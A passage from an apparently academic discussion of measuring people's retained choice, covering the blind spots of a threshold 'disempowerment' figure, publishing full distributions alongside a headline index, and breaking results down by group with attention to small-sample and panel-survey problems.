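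The disempowerment figure's most serious weakness as a measure of *retained* choice is that it doesn't count losses that leave people above the line. If everyone in World A went from four outcomes to two, they would lose half their options, but the figure would stay at 0 because they would still have 1 bit each. It would also stay at 0 if eight billion people each went from a billion outcomes to two. The figure doesn't measure power at the top either, since World B scores 0.90 whether the powerful person has a billion outcomes or two. Detecting that difference would take a separate statistic, such as the effective number of controllers.

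### Publishing the distribution

The simplest way to avoid choosing a line is to publish how many people have each amount of choice. The figures for World A would be ten people with 2 bits, and for World B, nine with 0 bits and one with 30. People who disagree about which summary rule to use could then use the same figures to work out the mean, the median, the share below any line, or Heitzig and Potham's score with any degree of inequality aversion.

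Publishing more figures has a political drawback, though. Berik points out that sets of separate indicators, often called dashboards, tend to get less attention than a single score, and quotes Klasen's later remark that "naming and shaming is much harder based on a dashboard". A government also can't tell from a dashboard what to do when one indicator improves and another gets worse. Berik recommends using an index together with a dashboard. The same could work for options, with a headline figure for the people who have least and the full distribution beside it.

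A distribution still doesn't identify who is at the bottom, so we also have to break the results down by group. Suppose a country has 900 people in its majority and 100 in a minority, and 10% of the majority and 60% of the minority are disempowered. The national figure is 15%. A year later, the majority's rate has fallen to 6% and the minority's has risen to 75%. The national figure has fallen to about 13%, which hides the increase among the minority.

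Choosing the groups raises the selection problem that Schmidt described. A breakdown by a single trait, such as sex or race, can miss differences within each group, such as class differences among women. Small groups are also hard to measure. A survey of 1,000 people may include only 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, so one person's answers would move the group's rate by 5 percentage points. Publishing results for very small groups can also reveal individuals' answers.

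Two surveys taken a year apart also can't show whether the same people are stuck if each survey questions different people. If 10% of people have no choice in each survey, they may be the same people, or everyone in the first group may have gained choices while others lost theirs. To find out, researchers have to question the same people both times.
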